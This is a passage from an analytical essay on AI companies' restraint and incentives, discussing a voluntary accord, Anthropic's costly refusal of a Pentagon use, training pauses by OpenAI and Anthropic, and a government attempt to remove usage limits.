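| Six companies sign the accord | Voluntary, with no penalty for a breach | Yes, because signing costs little | Good relations with the White House |

The last column lists possible motives, and outsiders can rarely tell which one was decisive. Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence that something besides the race affects what companies do, because it was expensive and could not have stopped the Pentagon from buying elsewhere. But a reputation for principle can attract customers and staff, so the company may have expected to recover part of the cost.

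There is no clear case on record of a company stopping dangerous work because its rival has stopped, and resuming only if the rival does, which is the restraint that matters most in a stag hunt. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in August, but each gave its own accidents and safeguards as the reason. OpenAI's condition for resuming in September was confidence in its own new safeguards. The company did not mention what Anthropic, Google or any Chinese developer was doing.

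No one forced the developers to do any of these things. Hegseth made the American government's main attempt to compel a developer in 2026, and he was trying to remove limits. If the Washington decision stands, a company that wants to forbid a lawful military use will risk losing all its Pentagon business, including work for the department's other contractors.
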